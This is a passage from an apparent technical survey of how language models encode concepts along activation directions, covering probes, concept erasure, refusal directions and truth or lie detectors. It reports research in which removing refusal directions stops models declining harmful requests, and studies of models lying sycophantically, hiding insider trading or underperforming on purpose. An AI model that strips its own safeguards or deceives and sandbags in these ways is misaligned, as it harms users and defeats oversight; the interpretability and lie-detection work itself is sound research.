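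A low score does not prove the opposite, as Kutluozen and colleagues note for curved encodings. Suppose a network represents only an angle between 0 and 360 degrees, as a point on a circle. The angle then determines the activation completely, but a linear function of the angle accounts for only about 30 per cent of the activation's variance. The same problem would affect the circular encoding of the days of the week. Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that their two variance-based tests understate factors that are rarely active, vary little or share their directions with others in superposition.

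These conditions are common in language models. In Llama-2-7B, the regularized direction for birth year had a variance of 3.8, compared with 25,570 for the largest principal component at that layer. Reverse R² for birth year would most likely be close to zero at that layer, even though changing the activation along the birth-year direction changes the decade the model predicts.

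## Concepts that occupy several directions

An activation vector at one layer and token position can represent the same concept along more than one direction. The directions may hold copies of the same information, each may represent a subtype of the concept, or they may together represent one feature that needs several dimensions. A common test removes a probe's direction and checks whether a new probe can still detect the concept, but it doesn't reliably distinguish these cases.

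### Copies and subtypes

Suppose a network encodes whether a statement is false along two orthogonal unit vectors u and v, so that every activation is y·u + y·v plus noise, with y = +1 for false statements and −1 for true ones. Because the two parts always agree, this is equivalent to a single encoding along u + v. A probe with enough training data will point along u + v, and removing that direction removes both parts. The two parts count as separate copies only if they can vary separately, for instance because some inputs affect v but not u. A probe that relied on u alone would miss those inputs.

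Subtypes can share part of their encoding. Let each subtype's direction consist of a common core of length c and a part of its own of length s, with the subtypes' own parts at right angles to the core and to each other. The cosine between two subtypes is then

c² / (c² + s²).

If the core and the specific part are equally long, the cosine is 0.5, and a probe trained on one subtype responds to the other at half strength. If the core is three times as long, the cosine is 0.9.

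### The days of the week

Some features cannot be reduced to single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. It gives latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds as an example of parts that exclude each other. A circular feature, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ, meets neither condition. The coordinates are dependent because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and they don't exclude each other because both are usually nonzero.

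Engels and colleagues searched for concepts that occupy several directions using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. They grouped similar directions and plotted the part of the activations that each group could reconstruct. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order in the plot for one group, and the months did the same in the plot for another.

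Researchers tested whether models use the circle that represents the days of the week by giving them 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers then moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 problems, about what guessing would give, so having the circle doesn't mean a model uses it for this task.

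Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) retested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time of day, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by little more than a minute. An equally large shift outside the plane of the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

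Prompts that hedged between two days moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line from one of the days, so they did not fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. A smooth curve through a concept's known positions can therefore cross regions that have no meaning in the network. The researchers tested only this concept, whose values are discrete, and a continuous concept such as colour may behave differently.

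On either account, the days of the week are one realization that takes up two dimensions, so a researcher who counted directions would count two realizations instead of one. Removing Monday's direction leaves Tuesday and Sunday exactly as far apart as before, because they differ only along the perpendicular axis.

### Counting directions by removing them

The best-known way to look for further directions is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) to strip information such as gender from text representations. The procedure has four steps:

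1. Fit a linear probe to the labelled activations and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every activation x with x − (w · x)w, so that the probe gives every example the same score.
3. Fit a new probe to the changed activations and remove its direction in the same way.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better on held-out examples than guessing the most common label, and count the rounds.

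Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They used 7,500 words with strong male associations, 7,500 with strong female associations and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier initially distinguished male from female words with 100 per cent accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy had fallen to 49.3 per cent, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85 per cent. They concluded that gender takes up dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions.

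However, the gendered words were selected by a single score, their projection on the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", so one direction was enough to define the label. The other directions that the classifiers found could also encode gender, but they could equally encode properties that tend to accompany a high score on that first direction.

INLP can also need several rounds when the network stores a concept along exactly one direction and nothing correlates with that concept. In the earlier example, the network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), and half of the texts in each class are happy. The logistic probe was close to (1, −0.75), and the difference of means was (1, 0). Removing either direction leaves one number per text.

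| Text | Activation | Left after removing (1, −0.75) | Left after removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Happy, no cat | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cat, not happy | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Happy cat | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

After the logistic probe's direction is removed, cat texts still score higher than the others in three of four pairs, an AUROC of 0.75. INLP therefore runs a second round, which finds the part of the original encoding that the first probe's direction did not cover. This part can be mistaken for a second cat direction. Removing the difference of means instead leaves no information about cats.

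Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found the same contrast in the GloVe data. INLP generally needed 10 to 15 rounds, whereas removing the difference of means took one step for two classes and two steps when they added the neutral words. Both methods reduced linear accuracy on the three classes to between 34 and 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They attribute the contrast to INLP's classifier, a support vector machine, which sets its direction by the examples nearest the boundary and largely ignores the rest. INLP's extra rounds improved two standard scores for gender bias and one for word similarity, but removing random directions had the same effect. This suggests that the number of rounds depends at least as much on the choice of classifier as on the number of ways GloVe encodes gender.

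### Erasing a concept in one step

Erasing a concept in a single step does not prove that the concept has a single realization. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear prediction of a concept is impossible exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. "Impossible" here means that no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, including the loss of logistic regression.

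The main half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class's mean activation. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the average output. Replacing every example with its class mean therefore cannot raise the loss. If the means are all equal, every example becomes the same point, and the predictor can do no better than a constant. The other half shows that if the means differ, logistic regression can always do better than a constant.

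Many edits make the means equal. The LEACE formula gives the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean activation, and W rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated. P projects onto the differences between the class means in the rescaled space, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the formula scores x with a probe, subtracts the average score, multiplies the result by the difference between the class means, and subtracts that from x. For the cat texts, the probe is (1, −0.75) and the difference between the means is along (1, 0). Happy texts with and without a cat then both land on (1.1, 0.8), and the other texts land on (0.5, 0). This removes "cat" and leaves the "happy" step unchanged at (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out (1, 0) instead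 would have shortened that step to (0, 0.8).

For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled space, whether the concept has one realization or twenty, so the number of directions it removes doesn't measure the number of realizations. INLP's count can far exceed that number.

### What survives within subgroups

Checking parts of the data separately can reveal encodings that a pooled test misses. In the earlier example with two settings, the network encodes the concept as y·u in setting A and as y·v − 0.5·y·u in setting B. The difference of means in an equal mix points along u + 2v. Removing it leaves the direction 2u − v, on which positive cases average +0.89 in setting A and −0.89 in setting B. These averages cancel when the data are pooled, so a new linear probe finds nothing. A probe fitted to A alone still reaches an AUROC of about 0.994, and so does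 one fitted to B alone, with the opposite sign.

Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated the problem. They note that a classifier may be unable to recover gender across a whole set of biographies but can still recover it among the nurses. To counter this, they suggest fitting each round's classifier on biographies from a single profession.

Correlated labels can leave the same kind of residue even when the network has only one direction for a concept. When 80 per cent of the cat texts but only 20 per cent of the others were happy, the difference of means was (1.36, 0.48), a blend of the cat and happy vectors. Projecting out this blend leaves a third of the cat vector's length, so a probe can still separate cat texts from the rest among happy texts alone.

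He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a limit on erasing one of two correlated binary labels. No erasure can block linear prediction of that label both in the pooled data and within each group of the other label, unless it also destroys the linear signal for the other label. They tested the erasure method LEACE on image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs. The erased attribute remained readable within groups in all four models, and the gap between the pooled and within-group tests grew as the correlation increased. They found the same problem in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After erasure, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

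A concept that is still decodable after erasure may have a second realization, but a researcher has to rule out more ordinary explanations first. Refitting with the difference of means guards against a badly estimated first direction. Making the concept equally common in each subgroup guards against the effect that He and colleagues describe. Even then, the concept could remain decodable through something that accompanies it in one subgroup but not another, such as sofas in one set of cat texts and gardens in another. The 85 per cent accuracy that a nonlinear network reached on GloVe is ambiguous for the same reasons, since INLP and LEACE are designed to block only linear prediction.

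### Refusal as one direction or a cone

Refusal is a standard test case because researchers can compare their readings of the activations with the model's behavior. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction determines whether a chat model declines a request. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) describes their method as taking the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. Suppressing the direction made refusals rarer, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. These results establish that the direction influences refusal, but not whether other directions do too.

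Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other directions by optimising for the effect on the model's output instead of comparing average activations. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, in the form of cones. A cone consists of all sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the b's are orthogonal unit vectors and no λ is negative. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The results were graded, however. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions that they sampled from a cone had only a weak effect, and this happened sooner in small Qwen models than in large ones.

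A cone of this kind need not mean that the network has many encodings of refusal. Suppose later layers compute a refusal score using a single weight vector g of length 1. Adding any direction with a positive component along g raises the score, and five orthogonal directions can each have a component of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Adding any of the five would then induce refusal, even though the later layers use only g. Removing a direction is a stricter test, because if the refusal signal lies entirely along g, removing one of the five takes away only a fifth of it. A large effect from removing one direction would mean either that the score was close to the model's threshold for refusing or that the single-vector assumption is wrong.

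### Representational independence

Orthogonal directions can still interact. If r and v are orthogonal, removing v from a layer's activation doesn't change the score of a probe along r at that layer. But later layers compute their outputs from the changed activation and may write less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this on 128 harmful requests, using the difference-of-means refusal direction and a second refusal direction orthogonal to it. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

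They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer studied. They added a penalty for violations to their search and found several directions that were almost independent, in this sense, of the difference of means and of each other. Each influenced refusal more than random directions did, though the ones found later had weaker effects.

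Their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms comes from removing several directions together. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as they removed more of the independent directions, whereas combining difference-of-means directions from several layers brought no improvement. The independent directions therefore behave more like separate contributions to a sum than like redundant copies that are each enough to produce a refusal. With two such copies, removing only one would change nothing.

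Directions found by optimisation can control a network, but the network may not use them on ordinary text. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that changing the wording of a request can lower the activation along one of the independent directions, so that direction does respond to input. They acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

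### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model may decline a request because it is dangerous, lacks a necessary detail or calls for an ability the model does not have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of requests that models may decline. Six concern safety or content policy: general harm, a second set of safety requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits: requests that treat it as a human and requests for things it cannot do. Two cover incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer. The last covers harmless requests that sound harmful, which models sometimes refuse by mistake.

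For each category, they took the difference between the mean activations on 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Most cosines between the resulting directions in Gemma 2 9B were well below 1, with 0.4 to 0.6 as typical values. The full range was wide:

| Pair of categories | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| No determinate answer and impossible tasks | 0.80 |
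| Treating the model as human and incomplete requests | 0.46 |
| General harm and treating the model as human | 0.23 |
| Mistaken refusals and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

The categories formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for limits and missing information.

Sampling error does not explain the differences. When Joad and colleagues drew new sets of 32 requests from the same category, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99. Some categories had fewer than 64 requests, so their samples must have overlapped, but larger categories gave similar figures.

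Topic is a more serious rival explanation, because requests about crime and requests about missing attachments differ in subject as well as in the type of refusal they provoke. Joad and colleagues sorted the requests into 18 subject areas and found that every refusal category covered many of those areas. They also rewrote requests to keep the subject but provoke another type of refusal, then computed new directions from the rewritten requests. Turning safety requests into requests for things the model cannot do raised the number of steered responses that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two of the other five rewrites had no measurable effect, and the remaining three added only 4 to 7 responses out of 50, which could be chance. The directions probably track the type of refusal, but the controls support this much better for one pair of types than for the rest.

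A cosine of about 0.5 is also weaker evidence of a shared core than it looks. Joad and colleagues subtracted the same mean activation, taken over one pool of harmless requests, to get the directions for 10 of the 11 categories. If the mean activations for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless requests were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two difference vectors would then meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of exactly 0.5, even without a common refusal component. Evidence for a shared core therefore has to come from experiments that change the activations.

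### The effects of adding and removing refusal directions

Joad and colleagues first steered the models, adding one direction at a time as the model responded to 200 requests. Half the requests were harmful and half harmless, and by design the unsteered model refused half of each kind. At the highest strength, steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 per cent of each kind. Results in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B were mostly similar, although the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen close to its unsteered refusal rate.

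The effects are nearly identical partly because a model that refuses almost everything leaves little room for refusal rates to differ. At a moderate strength in Gemma, refusals of harmless requests ranged from 38 per cent with the directions for incomplete or impossible requests to 82 per cent with the one for professional advice. Joad and colleagues note that the curves have the same general shape but rise faster for the safety directions.

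Even at full steering strength, the wording of the refusals differed between directions. When Gemma was steered along the direction for being treated as human and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of theft. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it did not understand. On 25 harmful requests per direction, all of Gemma's refusals with the first direction cited inability, and 76 per cent with the second treated the request as unclear. In Llama, the wording matched the direction less closely, and the direction for being treated as human most often produced safety refusals.

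Joad and colleagues then removed a single safety direction. Gemma no longer refused any requests about hate speech, crime or inappropriate topics. In the four categories about limits and missing information, it still refused 34 to 45 per cent of the requests, all of which it had refused before the removal. The researchers report that roughly 30 to 50 per cent of refusals in these categories remained across the three models, and infer that such refusals depend on further components. The Gemma figures are the most reliable because the researchers chose requests that Gemma refused and reused them for the other models, which may not have refused all of them originally.

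Some of the remaining refusals may have little to do with a refusal encoding. For example, a model asked to transcribe a recording that nobody attached may ask for the file whether or not its safety direction has been removed. The classifier that Joad and colleagues used counts some requests for clarification as refusals, and human annotators disagreed about such cases. The number of refusals that remain also depends heavily on how researchers estimate the direction. On the same 227 requests, removing one safety direction from Gemma ended 2 per cent of refusals, while removing another, estimated from a different selection of the same dataset, ended 76 per cent. The refusals that remain after removing one direction therefore have the same competing explanations as what remains after erasing one probe.

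### Shared and specific latents

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to study refusal without starting from differences of means. For each of the 11 categories, they ranked latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. They kept the top 1,000 of 16,384 latents at each of three layers in Gemma. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents were on all 11 lists. Others were on only one or a few lists and matched particular reasons for refusing, such as requests for exact predictions of the future or for drawings.

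Such long lists probably exaggerate the overlap. A sparse autoencoder activates few latents at any one token, so many of the 1,000 may hardly differ between refused and answered requests. Steering with short lists provides more convincing evidence. The average direction of a category's top ten latents increased refusals in much the same way as the original directions did, while random latents had much weaker and less regular effects. Even the shared latents are hard to interpret as single concepts. One seemed to represent requests to write harmful messages when the researchers looked at all the data, but requests in an unsupported medium when they looked at the category of impossible tasks.

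### How several encodings can have one effect

A model with three coordinates is enough to reproduce the main findings. The first coordinate determines whether the network refuses, the second how much of its output is about safety, and the third how much is about its own inability. In this model, safety refusals lie along d₁ = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and inability refusals along d₂ = (0.71, 0, 0.71), so the cosine between them is 0.5. Adding either direction at strength α raises the first coordinate by 0.71α, so both have the same effect on the refusal rate, and the choice of direction changes only the style of the refusal.

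Removing d₁ eliminates safety refusals completely. It changes an inability refusal from d₂ to d₂ − 0.5·d₁ = (0.35, −0.35, 0.71), which keeps half of its original refusal score. Whether the network still declines depends on its threshold, so some of these refusals would disappear and others remain. The two directions are therefore distinct and both produce refusals under steering, but removing d₁ only partly removes d₂. Steering alone could not have revealed this arrangement, because any direction with a positive first coordinate would have passed that test.

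A probe along d₁ gives a safety refusal a score of 1, an inability refusal 0.5 and an ordinary answer 0. Without noise, it separates both kinds of refusal from ordinary answers with a perfect AUROC. But a threshold set halfway between safety refusals and ordinary answers would be 0.5, the same score that inability refusals get, so with a little noise the probe would miss about half of the inability refusals.

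## Truth probes tested on different kinds of truth and falsehood

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether a language model has one direction for truth or many. Both sides rely mainly on transfer tests.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each kind of training data and a column for each kind of test data. Each cell gives the AUROC of a probe trained on the row's data and tested on the column's. In the diagonal cells, the training and test data are of the same kind. Yang and colleagues note that neuroscientists also use this test and call the result cross-condition generalization performance.

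A low score off the diagonal has to be compared with the diagonal score in the same column, which comes from a probe trained on the target cases. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. It scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82 on them, so the activations contained a signal that the two-city probe missed.

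Researchers often also test a probe trained jointly on many kinds of data. Including the target kind in training shows whether one direction can work for every kind, while excluding it shows whether the probe works on a kind it wasn't trained on. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested them on three other question sets. They then trained probes jointly on several sets, always excluding the one used for testing.

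| Model | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on other sets | Joint probe on sets left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

In Mistral 7B, the single-source probe did worse than guessing, but a direction learned from other sets worked fairly well. The GPT-2 models gained little from this approach. Cho and colleagues cannot tell whether size or chat training explains the difference, because all their models below a billion parameters were base models and all the larger ones were chat models.

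### Three explanations of a failed transfer

A truth probe can fail on a new kind of case because the network does not represent truth there, because the network represents it differently, or because the probe learned something that was only correlated with truth in its training data.

When a probe fails on a new kind of data, training another probe on that data tests whether the information is absent. Cho and colleagues found that their TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers. New probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present in the model's activations. Poulis and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether equations with three arithmetic operations were correct, and even a probe trained on such equations reached only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answers, or it may have encoded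 them nonlinearly or at another token position. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers.

A target-trained probe's success is weaker evidence that the network learned a representation, because in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, linear probes also recovered the two underlying factors from the untrained network.

Training a new probe on the target also cannot show whether truth is encoded differently there or a probe has learned a correlate of truth, because the new probe should succeed in either case. Telling these apart requires test cases in which truth and the suspected correlate conflict. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built such a test for compliance with instructions. The user asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule,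 and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. On this test in Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on true and false statements in a chat format scored 0.105 because it almost always ranked the compliant falsehoods above the non-compliant truths.

The same probe scored 1.000 on another test, in which earlier examples had made false answers more likely than true ones. It had therefore confused truth with compliance, not with the probability of the text in general. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on similar statements, adding one more topic and questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test without having trained on bracketed sums. This favours the explanation that the first probe had learned a correlate of truth, because the original topics and formats were sufficient once the training data included examples that separated truth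 from compliance. They point out that the new probe's success is unsurprising, since they designed its training data to remove these confounders, and that other correlates probably remain.

A probe can also transfer from one kind of truth to another because it detects something correlated with truth. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four chat models answer questions about mathematics and about film actors. After each answer, Lu asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu recorded the activation at the end of the answer, before this follow-up question, and looked at the cases where the model confidently rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one.

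Difference-of-means probes trained on correct and incorrect answers in one subject tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected in the other subject. This order held in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.87. The signal that transferred between subjects was therefore closer to the model's own judgement than to correctness. These conflict cases were a selected group, so the AUROCs do not estimate how often such a probe would err on ordinary answers. For a detector of factual errors, the model's judgement is only a correlate of the target, but a lie detector may need exactly this signal because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes.

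### The truth direction and the word "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, made the best-known early case for a general truth direction. They tested LLaMA-2 models on simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". To find where the models represented a statement's truth or falsehood, they copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into the same prompt with a false one. Activations at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation strongly affected whether the model labeled it true, so they trained their probes there.

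In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four") classified Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations moved the model's verdict on false translations 85 per cent of the way to its usual verdict on true ones. A logistic regression direction from the same data moved it 33 per cent of the way.

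Levinstein and Herrmann had shown the same year that earlier truth probes, by Azaria and Mitchell, failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark took this seriously because a probe trained on affirmative statements might detect a close association, such as the one between Paris and France, instead of truth. That association is present in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. Similarly, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it was +0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. As a control, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual text. These probes did worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability conflicted, so the successful truth probes were detecting more than plausibility.

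In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, a general direction and a polarity-sensitive one. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gives a simple way to calculate both. Let t₁ be the average activation for true affirmative statements minus the average for false ones, and let t₂ be the same difference for negated statements. Then

general direction ∝ t₁ + t₂, and polarity-sensitive direction ∝ t₁ − t₂.

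In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, t₁ and t₂ had a cosine of −0.415. A probe along t₁ therefore scored 0.981 on affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction scored 0.954. If t₁ and t₂ have length 1, t₂ has a positive projection on their sum (1 − 0.415 = 0.585 before normalisation).

The two accounts of the failure may overlap. The polarity-sensitive direction gives high scores to true affirmative statements and false negated ones. In the data on cities, these are the statements that pair a city with its own country. The direction that Bürger and colleagues describe as part of how truth is encoded could therefore be the association between a city and its country, which Marks and Tegmark treat as a correlate of truth.

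### Layer, task and instruction

Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones nearly perfectly. Between layers 4 and 10, they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, they ranked both affirmative and negated statements well.

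They also measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38 per cent and the general one about 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33 per cent. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one, which was fading. This suggests that early layers represent whether the city and country match, and later layers combine this with the word "not". Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false for affirmative and negated statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and the same later still.

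Truth becomes readable at different depths for different tasks. Poulis and colleagues compared simple facts, negations and pairs of facts with counting tasks and arithmetic. Probes worked best in early to middle layers for the first three, but in much later layers for arithmetic and longer counting tasks. A researcher who picked the best layer for simple facts could therefore wrongly conclude that the model does not represent whether sums are correct.

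Poulis and colleagues found that probes did worse on counting statements once the list grew to three cities, even when trained on three-city lists. The two-city probe may have learned the outcome of a shortcut. The model can judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" without counting, by checking whether both cities are in France, but longer lists do not allow this. Alternatively, the model may encode the result of real counting along another direction. Statements also get longer as the lists grow, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this.

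Instructions also changed the probe directions. A probe trained on simple factual statements with "Is the following correct?" before them and "Answer:" after them was almost at right angles to one trained on the bare statements. The bare-statement probe's AUROC also fell sharply at some layers. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but removing "Answer" while keeping the question left the direction close to the one for bare statements. The shift therefore depends on the cue to reply as well as on the question, and it may reflect the model preparing its answer.

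Asking the model whether a statement was correct could also improve transfer. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts when the model read only the statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt included this question. A control prompt that said only "Read the following sentence" and ended in "Answer:" did not improve transfer. In the Gemma models, the gain appeared mainly for probes trained on counting tasks. All four models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.

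### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth instead of the difficulty, using statements that are true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirically, logically, within fiction ("Peter Pan can fly") or ethically. Another AI model generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types. The false ones differ from the true ones in several ways, so a probe could not identify them just by the word "not". For ethics, the researchers took 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset of moral judgements.

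They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions to learn which answers it would give without knowing the user's preference. They then repeated the questions with a biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. The model changed its answer to match the user's 8.5 per cent of the time. They paired each such lie with a case where the user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a detector of agreement cannot tell them apart.

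In expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement is then what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues label the true statement as the lie, which is an unusual use of the word. Under this labeling, a perfect detector of literal falsehood would get an AUROC of 0, and a perfect detector of violated expectations would get 1.

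In the main transfer matrix, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also did well on the other four and on some existing tests of deception, in which models concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed or lied while playing a role. They scored only about 0.55 on both sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

For sycophancy, a score of 0.55 means that the probes hardly separated the lies from the honest answers. For expectation-inverted lying, it means that the probes followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation consistently. A probe that blended the two could score near 0.5 because their effects would offset each other. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying tend to reverse the ranking of ordinary statements because they learned from the labels to treat true statements as lies.

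A probe trained on all the kinds together did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on narrower data failed to find it. The result rules out the possibility that no such direction exists, but the joint probe was tested only on kinds included in its training data. Ying and colleagues had also chosen layer 33 because probes transferred well there among the five types of truth, and another layer might have given different results for sycophancy.

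### Why the ordinary cosine can mislead

To explain the pattern, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions. The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted transfer only moderately, with an R² of 0.56 across pairs of datasets. It was close to zero both for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer reached 0.99, and for sycophancy and definitional truth, where it reached only 0.60. They therefore used a Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary:

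cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 0.01, and the probes are w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem strongly opposed. But their Mahalanobis cosine is (4 − 0.09)/(4 + 0.09), or 0.96, because they differ only in the second coordinate, which hardly varies. Ying and colleagues estimated that the variation in their data was concentrated in at most a couple of hundred of the 8,192 dimensions, so two probes can differ in thousands of dimensions with little effect on their outputs.

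The Mahalanobis cosine is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is the ordinary correlation between the scores. Since each target-trained probe was nearly perfect, a transferred probe whose scores correlate strongly with it should also do well. The R² of 0.98 therefore does little to explain why the scores agree for some kinds of truth and not for others. The cosine also can't predict performance on an unknown kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

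The result weakens the common argument that a low cosine between two probe directions shows different encodings. Cho and colleagues, for example, cite a cosine of 0.08 between their TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions. That near-zero value could come from dimensions that have no effect on the scores, so the failed transfer they report is stronger evidence than the cosine.

### Removing general and specific directions

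Ying and colleagues next looked for directions of different generality with a procedure they call Stratified INLP. It applies iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in two stages:

1. Fit a probe to all kinds of truth and lying together, remove its direction, and repeat. Then do the same for smaller groups of related kinds.
2. Fit probes to each kind separately using what remains, again removing one direction at a time.

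The first general direction classified between 85 per cent (logic) and 100 per cent (insider trading) of examples correctly, and the next four also did well across the different kinds of truth and falsehood. After the shared directions were removed, most of the remaining directions performed well on one kind and near chance on the rest. The number of shared directions removed before the second stage is 14 in the main text and 21 in an appendix, so the boundary between shared and specific directions is somewhat arbitrary.

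The five general directions are not necessarily five separate encodings of truth, since INLP with logistic regression can take several rounds to remove a single encoding. Each specific direction could instead reflect a quirk in how one dataset was made. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements may contain such quirks.

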